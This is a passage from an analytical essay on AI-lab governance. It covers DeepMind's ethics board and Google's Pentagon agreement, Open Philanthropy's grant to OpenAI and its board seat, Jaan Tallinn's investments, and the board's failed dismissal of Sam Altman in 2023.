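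On February 11, 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, show that an internal ethics review preceded the withdrawal, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. According to press reports of April 27, Google signed a classified agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers this provision unenforceable. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

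These terms conflict with the 2014 promise if it covered military purposes in general. It is unknown whether the promise still had legal force by then. The founders may have agreed to give it up, or it may have lapsed when DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

Turner had tried to prevent the agreement. He sent Hassabis 25 pages of draft contract language and oversight rules, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, but Turner never heard what they concluded. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work. Turner is a campaigner explaining why he resigned, and he warns readers that they cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. His account is not the only source for the change to the principles or the reported wording of the agreement.

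Refusal would have been costly. When Anthropic turned down similar terms, the government labeled it a supply chain risk, which hurt its sales to businesses. Staff pressure had some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped the contract in 2018 and some of its researchers had just backed Anthropic in court. Employees had no formal authority over either decision, but their protests had more documented effect than anything the ethics board did.

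### What the founders got instead

Hassabis has a better defense for selling DeepMind to Google than the history of the board suggests. Five years after the sale, Hodson found that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind. It had paid for years of research with no obvious product, including AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Hassabis now runs Google's AI research, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. If the two had kept a small independent company, they might have avoided moral compromises but had little influence.

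Hassabis himself makes a case of this kind. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through rules that would work even if nobody at Google could be trusted. He then put his energy into building real trust, so that he could help decide safety issues as they arose. He gave up on formal authority and tried to gain real authority instead. A trusted insider learns more than an outside board and can act before a plan is final.

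Turner asks what the seat has produced, and argues that if people with Hassabis's influence could not get one binding limit into the Pentagon agreement, they are unlikely to get one anywhere else. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says Google's terms were close to the worst he had thought possible. An ethics review apparently did lead Google to give up a drone weapons project, which counts against Turner's bleakest reading, though nobody has shown that Hassabis was behind the decision. Hassabis's influence is also personal, so a supporter who counted on DeepMind's safeguards in 2014 now depends on whether Google keeps him and whether he still judges the risks as that supporter would.

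Hassabis no longer appears to think a seat inside one company is enough. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026) reports that he has asked for a standards body within the US government to govern companies with the most advanced models, modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would also bind Google's competitors, so he could want it for commercial reasons as well as safety.

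### The six assumptions at DeepMind

The right did not last in any form that outsiders can see. The ethics board lapsed, and Google replaced the condition on military use with a policy that it later loosened. The contract over AGI may still exist, but a supporter has no way to find out and would be unwise to rely on it.

It is harder to judge whether the holders stayed committed. Hassabis may have cared as much about safety in 2025 as he did in 2014 and changed his mind about armies because the world had changed. That would be little comfort to someone who sold the company or worked there on the understanding that armies would never use the technology. People who rely on someone else's control right depend on that person's later judgments, including ones they would have rejected.

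The board was poorly informed from the start, since its members were still learning about AI two years after Google bought DeepMind. Classified work makes this problem much worse, because even Google may not learn how the Pentagon uses its models.

No public account records a decision by the ethics board, so it provides no example of a holder of control using it. The founders did act by asking for independence, but Google refused. Their strongest remaining move was to resign and take the best researchers with them. TIME identifies a reason Hassabis might never do so: he wants to create AGI, and only a few very large companies have enough computing power for it. Resigning would therefore put his life's goal at risk, and even someone devoted to safety can be unwilling to do that.

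Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is the closest thing to a lasting action, and no one has reported that Google reversed it. But Google made that decision through its own internal review, and the broader Pentagon agreement followed less than three months later.

How much harm the bargain did depends on what would have happened without it. Facebook might have bought DeepMind and promised less, or the founders might have stayed independent and moved more slowly. Google's money and computers surely helped DeepMind make faster progress than it could have made by selling games. Musk had seen some of DeepMind's work as an investor, and Olson says that Google's purchase was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI. A sale to Facebook might well have alarmed him just as much. Still, the founders' attempt to place AGI under careful control helped create a second laboratory with the same goal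 and strong reasons to hurry.

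## The donor's own record of Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for its bargain with OpenAI in March 2017, before anyone knew how it would turn out. Readers can therefore compare those reasons with later events without allowing for hindsight. But this is one party's account, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication, so it was unlikely to contain anything that would embarrass OpenAI.

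### The reasons of March 2017

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organization that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Google already owned DeepMind, so no charity could buy a board seat there with a grant. Holden Karnofsky said at a public event in June 2017 that Open Philanthropy knew how to build up an academic field by funding it but "had no idea how to make a difference with industry", according to a transcript published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017). OpenAI was a leading laboratory that was still a charity and could accept a grant.

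OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger partnership, in which the $30 million was general support that OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy relied on Karnofsky's presence, rather than control over the money, to influence the laboratory as a whole.

Open Philanthropy also had doubts about OpenAI's strategy. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasized distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks or increase them, for example if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, whom it called "highly value-aligned", but expected that some might arise. Karnofsky was blunter at the June event, calling the grant a "big risky swing". He trusted the founders' intentions, but thought his own organization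 had stronger ties to the safety community and wanted its views to help shape OpenAI.

The table compares what Open Philanthropy wrote with the six assumptions behind later control.

| Assumption | What Open Philanthropy wrote | What it left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| The right lasts | The money would run for three years, with a review before any renewal | How long the seat would last and who would fill it after Karnofsky |
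| Its holder stays committed to safety | Karnofsky expected to argue for safety research | What would happen if his views or loyalties changed |
| The holder learns of trouble in time | He would attend staff and other meetings about once a week | Whether OpenAI had to tell him about a dangerous result |
| The holder acts | He would encourage research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research | When he would oppose the managers |
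| The action holds | Nothing | What he could do if the other directors outvoted him |
| The support costs less than the influence is worth | Why the cause justified so large a grant, and that general support was probably useful in itself | Whether the money or the endorsement might bring dangerous AI closer |

A director could do everything on Karnofsky's list of tasks by persuasion. Open Philanthropy was paying for influence and mentioned no plan to stop anything, so it would be unfair to judge the grant as if it had bought a veto. But a supporter who expected the seat to restrain OpenAI in a crisis was relying on a power that the donor had never claimed to have.

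Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It would then consider whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. Under this test, even a bad laboratory would pass if it seemed to be improving under the donor's influence. The person best placed to judge that improvement was the director whose work the review would assess.

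Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Both men were OpenAI researchers and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisors' views when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading candidates, though it did not say which advisors it had asked. Karnofsky also said at the June event that he and Cari Tuna, one of the donors whose fortune Open Philanthropy was giving away, had the final say on grants. If they followed that procedure here, he helped approve a grant that gave him a board seat at the laboratory where his future brother-in-law worked. These ties probably gave him better information about OpenAI than a stranger would have had, but they also made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

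He said that Open Philanthropy had consulted other groups before making the grant, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center concerned with similar dangers. He did not report their advice, and he conceded that asking them did not make the decision right. He also described an internal procedure in which staff assigned probabilities to predictions about each grant and could later score them. Open Philanthropy published no such predictions for OpenAI, so outsiders cannot judge the grant by a standard the donor set for itself.

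### One vote on a changing board

The seat gave Karnofsky one vote among several. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. At the end of 2017 the directors were Musk, Altman, Karnofsky and three OpenAI employees: Chris Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The board had eight members at the end of 2020 and nine after a former congressman joined in May 2021.

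Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other eight directors on the nine-member board independently backed the managers with probability 0.8. The chance of a four-to-four split, which Karnofsky's vote would settle, would be 70 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴, or about 5%. A director can also question managers, ask for documents and persuade colleagues, and Karnofsky oversaw safety and governance work jointly with one other director. But none of this lets him stop a decision that most of the board supports.

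One of two important decisions the board faced while Karnofsky was a member was the creation of OpenAI's for-profit company in 2019. OpenAI's announcement that March listed him as a director, but the public record doesn't describe his part in the decision. He may have strengthened the nonprofit's control over the company, or he may have accepted a structure he disliked because he couldn't get a better one.

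The other decision was whether to keep Altman. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out before they left OpenAI in 2021. They failed, according to three people familiar with the attempt, and the scientist went on to form Anthropic. Karnofsky was still a director in the first half of that year and had close personal ties to the group. He probably knew more about its complaints than most directors, but those ties would also have given him a reason to stay out of the decision. Nobody has reported what he did. The episode shows that researchers could bring a serious complaint to a board with a safety-minded donor on it and still fail. It does not prove that the board ignored a danger, since other directors may have had good reasons to keep Altman.

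Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber, Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release at the time. Contributors to *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, an online discussion, noticed that his name had disappeared from OpenAI's website. One of them was surprised because the seat had been a major condition of the grant.

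He stayed on the board for about a year and a half after the three years of funding should have ended, so OpenAI did not remove him when the money stopped. He left because of a family tie that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017. When safety-minded researchers left OpenAI for a rival, its board therefore lost one of its safety-minded directors as well.

Helen Toner joined the board on September 8, 2021, shortly before Karnofsky's name disappeared. She worked at a Georgetown University research center and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers from this, and from his belief that the seat was permanent, that Karnofsky picked her as his successor. A reader commented on the article that the agreement covered only three years and had expired, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced the board to accept her. Open Philanthropy's own explanation does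 not fully support either reading, because Open Philanthropy gave a term for the grant but not for the seat, and did not mention a right to name a successor.

When she resigned after taking part in Altman's dismissal, Toner (2023) confirmed the year of her appointment but did not describe how she got the seat. The evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's outlook remained on the board through her after its formal right to a seat had ended. As a director, she owed her duty to OpenAI's mission and had no obligation to follow her former employer's wishes.

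According to Loeber, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy mostly funded. He objected that this made their votes predictable and their independence questionable. A donor who wants lasting influence would like a successor to share its views, but those shared views may make other people at the company trust the successor less.

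### What the people involved said later

In a January 2023 interview with Patel, a podcast host, Karnofsky said the grant was partly meant to get Open Philanthropy a board seat "for a few years" at an important early stage. He accepted that faster AI progress left less time to prepare and was bad if nothing else changed, but he disputed that OpenAI had done more harm than good. He credited it with setting some important precedents and guessed that, without it, a company less concerned about the risks would have been doing similar work. The published transcript garbles his verdict on the grant, so it is unclear whether he considered it one of the better grants.

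In 2017 he had been less worried about speed. When an audience member asked whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome, he replied that it was misleading to picture safety research and work on more powerful AI as being in a race. He thought safety research would become easier as powerful AI came closer, and doubted the value of ten years of pure safety research before anyone made progress on more capable systems. If he was right, a modest acceleration in 2017 did little harm, but it did more if useful safety research needs a long head start. The estimate of the grant's harm therefore depends on how much lead time safety research needs, a technical question that Open Philanthropy could not answer by holding a board seat.

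Someone involved on Open Philanthropy's side later reread messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. That person briefly described Karnofsky's work on the board, saying that he made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The same person said that Altman had offered the seat casually, as an invitation to join in, and not as a way to close a deal. This is believable, because early-stage companies often give seats to their main backers. It also suggests that OpenAI did not expect the seat to restrict it much, since people seldom casually give away a power that they expect to hurt them.

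According to another account, which reached the public secondhand, the grant led to positive changes at OpenAI, but a nondisclosure agreement prevented an Open Philanthropy employee from describing them. Directors usually have to keep board discussions confidential, so silence about details is not suspicious in itself. But without those details, outsiders cannot check the claim or tell whether Karnofsky changed a decision, lost an argument or supported what the managers already planned to do.

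Self-reports are more useful as evidence of what Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy intended. They made the case for a partnership in March 2017 and repeated it in June, before they had a disappointing result to explain away. Karnofsky's later judgments deserve more caution. He had an interest in defending a grant he had championed. By 2023 his wife was helping to run Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. He has since joined the company himself, and Wiblin, who interviewed him after the move, noted that his wife's position gave him a large financial stake in its success. That stake could just as easily bias him against OpenAI.

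Some supporters saw proof of the grant's value in OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier, so the connection is weak. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If the computing power used for training grew 4.2-fold each year, as one skeptic assumed, that 20% would amount to less than 0.1% of the total four years later.

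### Whether OpenAI needed the money

The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and other backers had pledged, but OpenAI did not have that money in the bank. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total expenses, which puts the total near $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year covered almost a third of that. The whole grant would have funded the laboratory for about eleven months at the 2017 rate.

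OpenAI would not necessarily have closed without the grant. The person who reread the messages from 2016 thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money, and created its for-profit company, somewhat before 2019. If so, the grant may have slowed its turn toward commercial investors. The original backers might also have given more. But pledges depend on the backers' goodwill, and Musk left the board in February 2018 after disagreements with the other leaders. The grant money may have been harder to replace by then than it had seemed when Open Philanthropy agreed to the grant a year earlier.

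One critic used a simple model to explain why the other funding mattered. In the model, each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract far larger sums, so a laboratory with n experiments has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one success.

- If it has no other money, $30 million gives it a 26% chance.
- If it already has $100 million, another $30 million raises its chance from 63% to 73%.
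- If it already has $1 billion, it is almost certain to succeed and the extra money makes practically no difference.

The model exaggerates the danger of running out of money, since investors also fund promising teams and smaller achievements. A laboratory that needed another $30 million did not have to show them a world-changing result first. The model is still useful because it separates the claim that OpenAI needed the grant to survive from the claim that the grant sped up its progress, which people often confuse. Even if OpenAI was certain to survive without the grant, it could have made slower progress.

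By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A later critic estimated that it could have funded a group the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about ten years at the institute's 2017 budget, or four at its 2020 budget.

But a shortage of money did not force Open Philanthropy to choose between these uses. It had recommended more than $100 million in grants in 2016, and Karnofsky told the audience at the GiveWell event that it still needed to raise its annual giving. It was also reluctant to provide too large a share of any one organization's budget, and wrote that this was already more of a concern with its other grantees in the field. It could have paid to set up new groups, but they would have needed capable people as well as money. Karnofsky's time was harder to replace than money. If he kept to his plan of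 weekly visits, he went to OpenAI about 150 times in three years while running a foundation.

### The price of an endorsement

Hoffman argued that if $30 million was a lot for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had substantially enlarged a laboratory that he thought made AI more dangerous. If the money meant little to OpenAI, the grant still gave it an endorsement. He also predicted that people deciding where to put their money or effort would mistake that endorsement for a consensus among experts.

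One reader offered Hoffman more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him the seat for free, and asked for money only so that it could refuse other groups more easily. Hoffman thought much of this was probably true, but that the downside he had identified remained, because the arrangement made Open Philanthropy a visible backer of OpenAI in a way that advice over lunch would not have. The same reader also suggested that no other organization could absorb so much money. Hoffman answered that this contradicted Open Philanthropy's stated reason for the grant, which was the partnership.

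His argument shows that the grant's dollar amount is a poor measure of the seat's downsides. It does not show that the bargain was a bad one, because a donor can accept both downsides if its influence is worth more. One later defender of the grant thought that employees mattered far more than the money. That person guessed that altruistically motivated people who went to work at OpenAI had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, although the grant was not responsible for most of them. If the endorsement accounted for 1% of this effect, it brought advanced AI forward by two to eleven days.

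The same defender argued that making the whole AI race 0.001% faster would be a small harm compared with the benefit of making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. An opponent replied that the acceleration was probably far greater, and that even 0.1% might outweigh the benefit of the extra focus. Neither had data for these numbers. The exchange is useful mainly because it shows that whether the grant did more good than harm depends on the size of the acceleration, which the published case for the grant did not discuss.

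By 2024, OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman, and criticism of the grant had become harsher. One critic argued that private organizations seldom turn down great wealth and power, so a laboratory that could gain both was always likely to put safety second. The critic concluded that everyone involved in recommending the grant should stay out of future decisions about AI safety.

Others replied that this judged a gamble by its outcome, since bettors thought Altman might well stay away after the board dismissed him, and the seat would have looked like a bargain if he had. They also warned that punishing every failed gamble would teach funders to avoid good ones. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2017, when he compared his organization's approach to venture capital, in which one great success can make up for nine failures. The comparison holds only if a failed grant does no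 harm beyond the money lost.

Other critics accepted the decision to buy the board seat but blamed Open Philanthropy for failing to keep it. In their view, a seat at a leading laboratory was among the most valuable things that people worried about AI had, and they gave it up without trying to keep it. Open Philanthropy could perhaps have asked in 2017 for the right to name Karnofsky's successor. Altman's casual offer suggests that OpenAI might have agreed, though he may have been casual because the offer included no such right. Even a permanent seat would have carried only one vote, but one vote can matter a great deal if the board shrinks.

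### Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn tried to gain influence by investing, which had an advantage over making a grant because his shares could rise in value and pay for safety work elsewhere. According to Semafor, he was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, though his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company. He also met regularly with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and offered to fund its safety research, but he put no money into it. When Amodei left to start Anthropic, Tallinn led its first major funding round, worth $124 million.

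Tallinn argued for giving a seat on Anthropic's board to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he considered "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", rather than taking one himself. His influence on the board would therefore depend on Muehlhauser's judgment as well as his own. He was also uneasy about the investment, calling it "proliferation", because another laboratory could intensify competition.

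By April 2023, Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. An institute he had helped to found had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and the laboratories he had funded had not signed it. Anthropic said it did not sign petitions as a matter of policy, so its refusal alone does not show that it rejected the concern. But Tallinn saw a contradiction between what people at the laboratories feared in private and what they would support in public. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, and believed it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, for safety reasons. But he was no longer sure that even a careful company should be doing such work.

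He has since defended the investment itself. He thinks well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors, perhaps on better terms. He also expects to have more to give away when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will most need it. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he admitted that the plan works poorly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell them. He also worried that investing would look like approval, the drawback Hoffman had identified in the grant to OpenAI.

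Tallinn's testimony carries some weight because he criticized a strategy that had made him money. It is weaker evidence of what his influence achieved, since he described few decisions that he changed. He later told Hsu, another podcast host, that he feared an AI that could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. By 2023 he had already stopped relying on investors for the main remedy and wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a new model.

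## How the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman failed

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. This is the only one of the four bargains in which the holders of a control right openly used it to overrule management.

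### The power the board held

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a New Yorker investigation, describes a board with a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success or even its survival. In its 2018 Charter, whose principles investors and employees later had to accept, OpenAI declared that its main duty was to humanity. It also promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project.

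In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and reserved anything above that for the nonprofit. It also warned investors that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their investment as a kind of donation.

Open Philanthropy never published how Holden Karnofsky, who held its board seat, responded to this change. According to the New Yorker investigation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Karnofsky objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and notes from the time record that he voted against it. But the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt an investigation. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him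 abstaining.

Microsoft put far more money into OpenAI than any donor but had no board seat. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that no investor had any power at board level, and OpenAI (2023) stated that its independent directors held no equity. Formally, investors could not outvote or replace the directors.

But Microsoft had other kinds of leverage. It supplied OpenAI's computing power. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company was taking a "massive dependency" on OpenAI and that he had wanted access to the partnership's intellectual property. Another passage that thezvi quotes describes a clause in a Microsoft deal that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. By the magazine's account, Altman denied that the clause existed when Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, confronted him about it. Amodei read it aloud, then made a colleague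 confirm to Altman that it existed. Altman does not remember this. The clause mattered because a company that cannot merge without its investor's consent may be unable to keep a promise to join forces with a safer rival.

### How four votes became enough

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, left that year, and OpenAI did not replace them. That left Altman, his deputy Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. A majority now took four votes instead of five. If the three departed members had stayed, Sutskever and the independent directors would have needed a fifth vote from one of them.

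In a sworn deposition on October 1, 2025, for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout that year, but it could use that power only because three directors happened to leave for their own reasons.

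When Altman became chief executive, he also agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirm this in a passage that thezvi quotes, and Brockman called the pact informal. Sutskever could not have used it in 2023 because Brockman was on Altman's side.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a second memo about Brockman. He sent the memos as disappearing messages and kept them from Altman, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

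Sutskever's answers to lawyers later showed that he had not checked some of the evidence with people who had firsthand knowledge. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, but did not check it with the executive who had told her. He named several people as witnesses to incidents but spoke to none of them, and as far as he knew the other directors did not either. Asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

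### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, the four directors fired Altman and removed both him and Brockman, the chairman, from the board. In theory, directors in their position might hesitate for several reasons, and Sutskever feared what Altman would do if he found out. They acted anyway, so the assumption that the holder of a control right will use it held in this case.

The board's announcement gave one reason for dismissing Altman, which was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board did not publish an example. Murati became interim chief executive. The announcement also said Brockman would stay and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned the same day.

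The dismissed managers began resisting almost at once. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Farrow and Marantz describe lawyers working beside his bedroom while investors and a crisis-communications manager joined by phone and video. He says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors said little in public, so employees, who had no vote on the dismissal but could affect whether it held, heard mainly from Altman's side.

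On Saturday, the remaining executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the directors' duty, which they owed to humanity and not to the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

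Her argument also had a practical problem. If the staff carried on the same work at another company, the end of OpenAI would not make anyone safer and would only put the work beyond the board's reach. The threat of ending OpenAI was therefore weak unless the directors could also keep the staff and the technology from going elsewhere.

The same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner denied this in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, saying that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' views. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered that the talks ended very quickly and that Anthropic had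 raised practical obstacles, but could not remember what they were. Microsoft's right to block mergers, if still in force, could have been one of them.

Murati, the board's new chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she used her time in the job to press for his return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Although a board can dismiss a chief executive in one vote, it also needs a replacement who is willing to run the company immediately.

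Microsoft then gave the staff somewhere to go. It announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella later testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could take the two men and a large part of OpenAI's staff. He also said he had feared a mass departure, which would have hurt both companies. He may have hoped never to use the subsidiary, but its existence made the threat of mass resignation credible.

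On Monday, November 20, OpenAI employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. A sale of employee shares was pending, and TIME put the company's valuation at more than $80 billion. Shares worth $1 million at the company's valuation earlier that year would have sold for about $2.8 million.

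Sutskever changed sides the same day. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that Sutskever deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned. His concern about dangerous AI may not have changed. He said in 2025 that he had not been worried about his own shares, and his answer to Toner suggests that he thought the destruction of OpenAI would be worse than Altman's return. Whatever his reasons, people could no longer count on him to keep Altman out.

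The dismissal was legally secure. Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had three of the four remaining votes. No investor or employee could remove them, and they kept their formal authority until they agreed to give it up.

### The terms of Altman's return

Altman demanded that the directors who had dismissed him resign. The directors wanted an outside investigation of his conduct and a new board independent enough to oversee it. On November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, D'Angelo would stay as a director, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, who became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

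Text messages that came out in Musk's lawsuit show how much say Altman and Microsoft had in choosing the new board. Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Nadella, with Taylor to handle the investigation of Altman himself. Microsoft's executives suggested and rejected other candidates. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella objected to two of them because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors.

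The messages also suggest that Altman did not get everything he wanted. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered Summers too "mercurial", and Altman complained about accepting Summers but wrote that he would do so to save the company. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Legally it could have, but Altman was asking whether Microsoft could accept the new board while Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff.

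When asked why none of the board candidates he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. One of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they had replaced. The nonprofit still controlled the company after the settlement, but through directors the chief executive had helped pick.

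### Whether safety was the reason

The new board's committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had accurately described their reason for dismissing Altman and had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

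Toner had said the same in December 2023, when she told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A safety motive would have made her look less reckless to people who shared her fears, so she had good reason to claim one if she had it. Her denial is therefore strong evidence that the board was not trying to stop a particular dangerous system.

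WilmerHale's conclusions are harder to check because OpenAI never released a full report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return was briefed orally on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", according to an extract in thezvi. The directors who commissioned the review had also joined the board after close conversations with Altman, but Sutskever, who had little reason to protect them, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence.

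The breakdown in trust was partly about safety. Toner testified in 2026 that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had also failed to tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. On another occasion, an employee took McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without first completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it to the board, though he had spent many hours briefing them before the employee spoke to McCauley.

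These incidents are relevant to the assumption that whoever holds a control right will learn of trouble in time. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about what Altman told them. The directors believed that Altman was already keeping information from them, and they expected the stakes for safety to rise. They feared that he would not tell them about a dangerous product, though they did not know of one.

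Altman told the jury in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. He has attributed some of the criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict. A chief executive who avoids conflict by telling each person what they want to hear could leave a board as badly informed as one who deceives it on purpose.

The evidence for the most serious safety claim is weak. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misrepresented whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming the allegation was true. Sutskever, whose information had come from Murati, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review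 or whether Altman had opposed one.

The 2026 testimony confirmed less than the number of witnesses suggests. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". But she was the main source for Sutskever's memo, so her testimony and his are largely one account. The evidence from Toner and McCauley is more independent, because they described what they themselves had not been told, though both were defending their own votes. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion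 OpenAI fortune during trial*. He therefore had a financial reason to protect the company, so his criticism of the man who ran it deserves some weight.

### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

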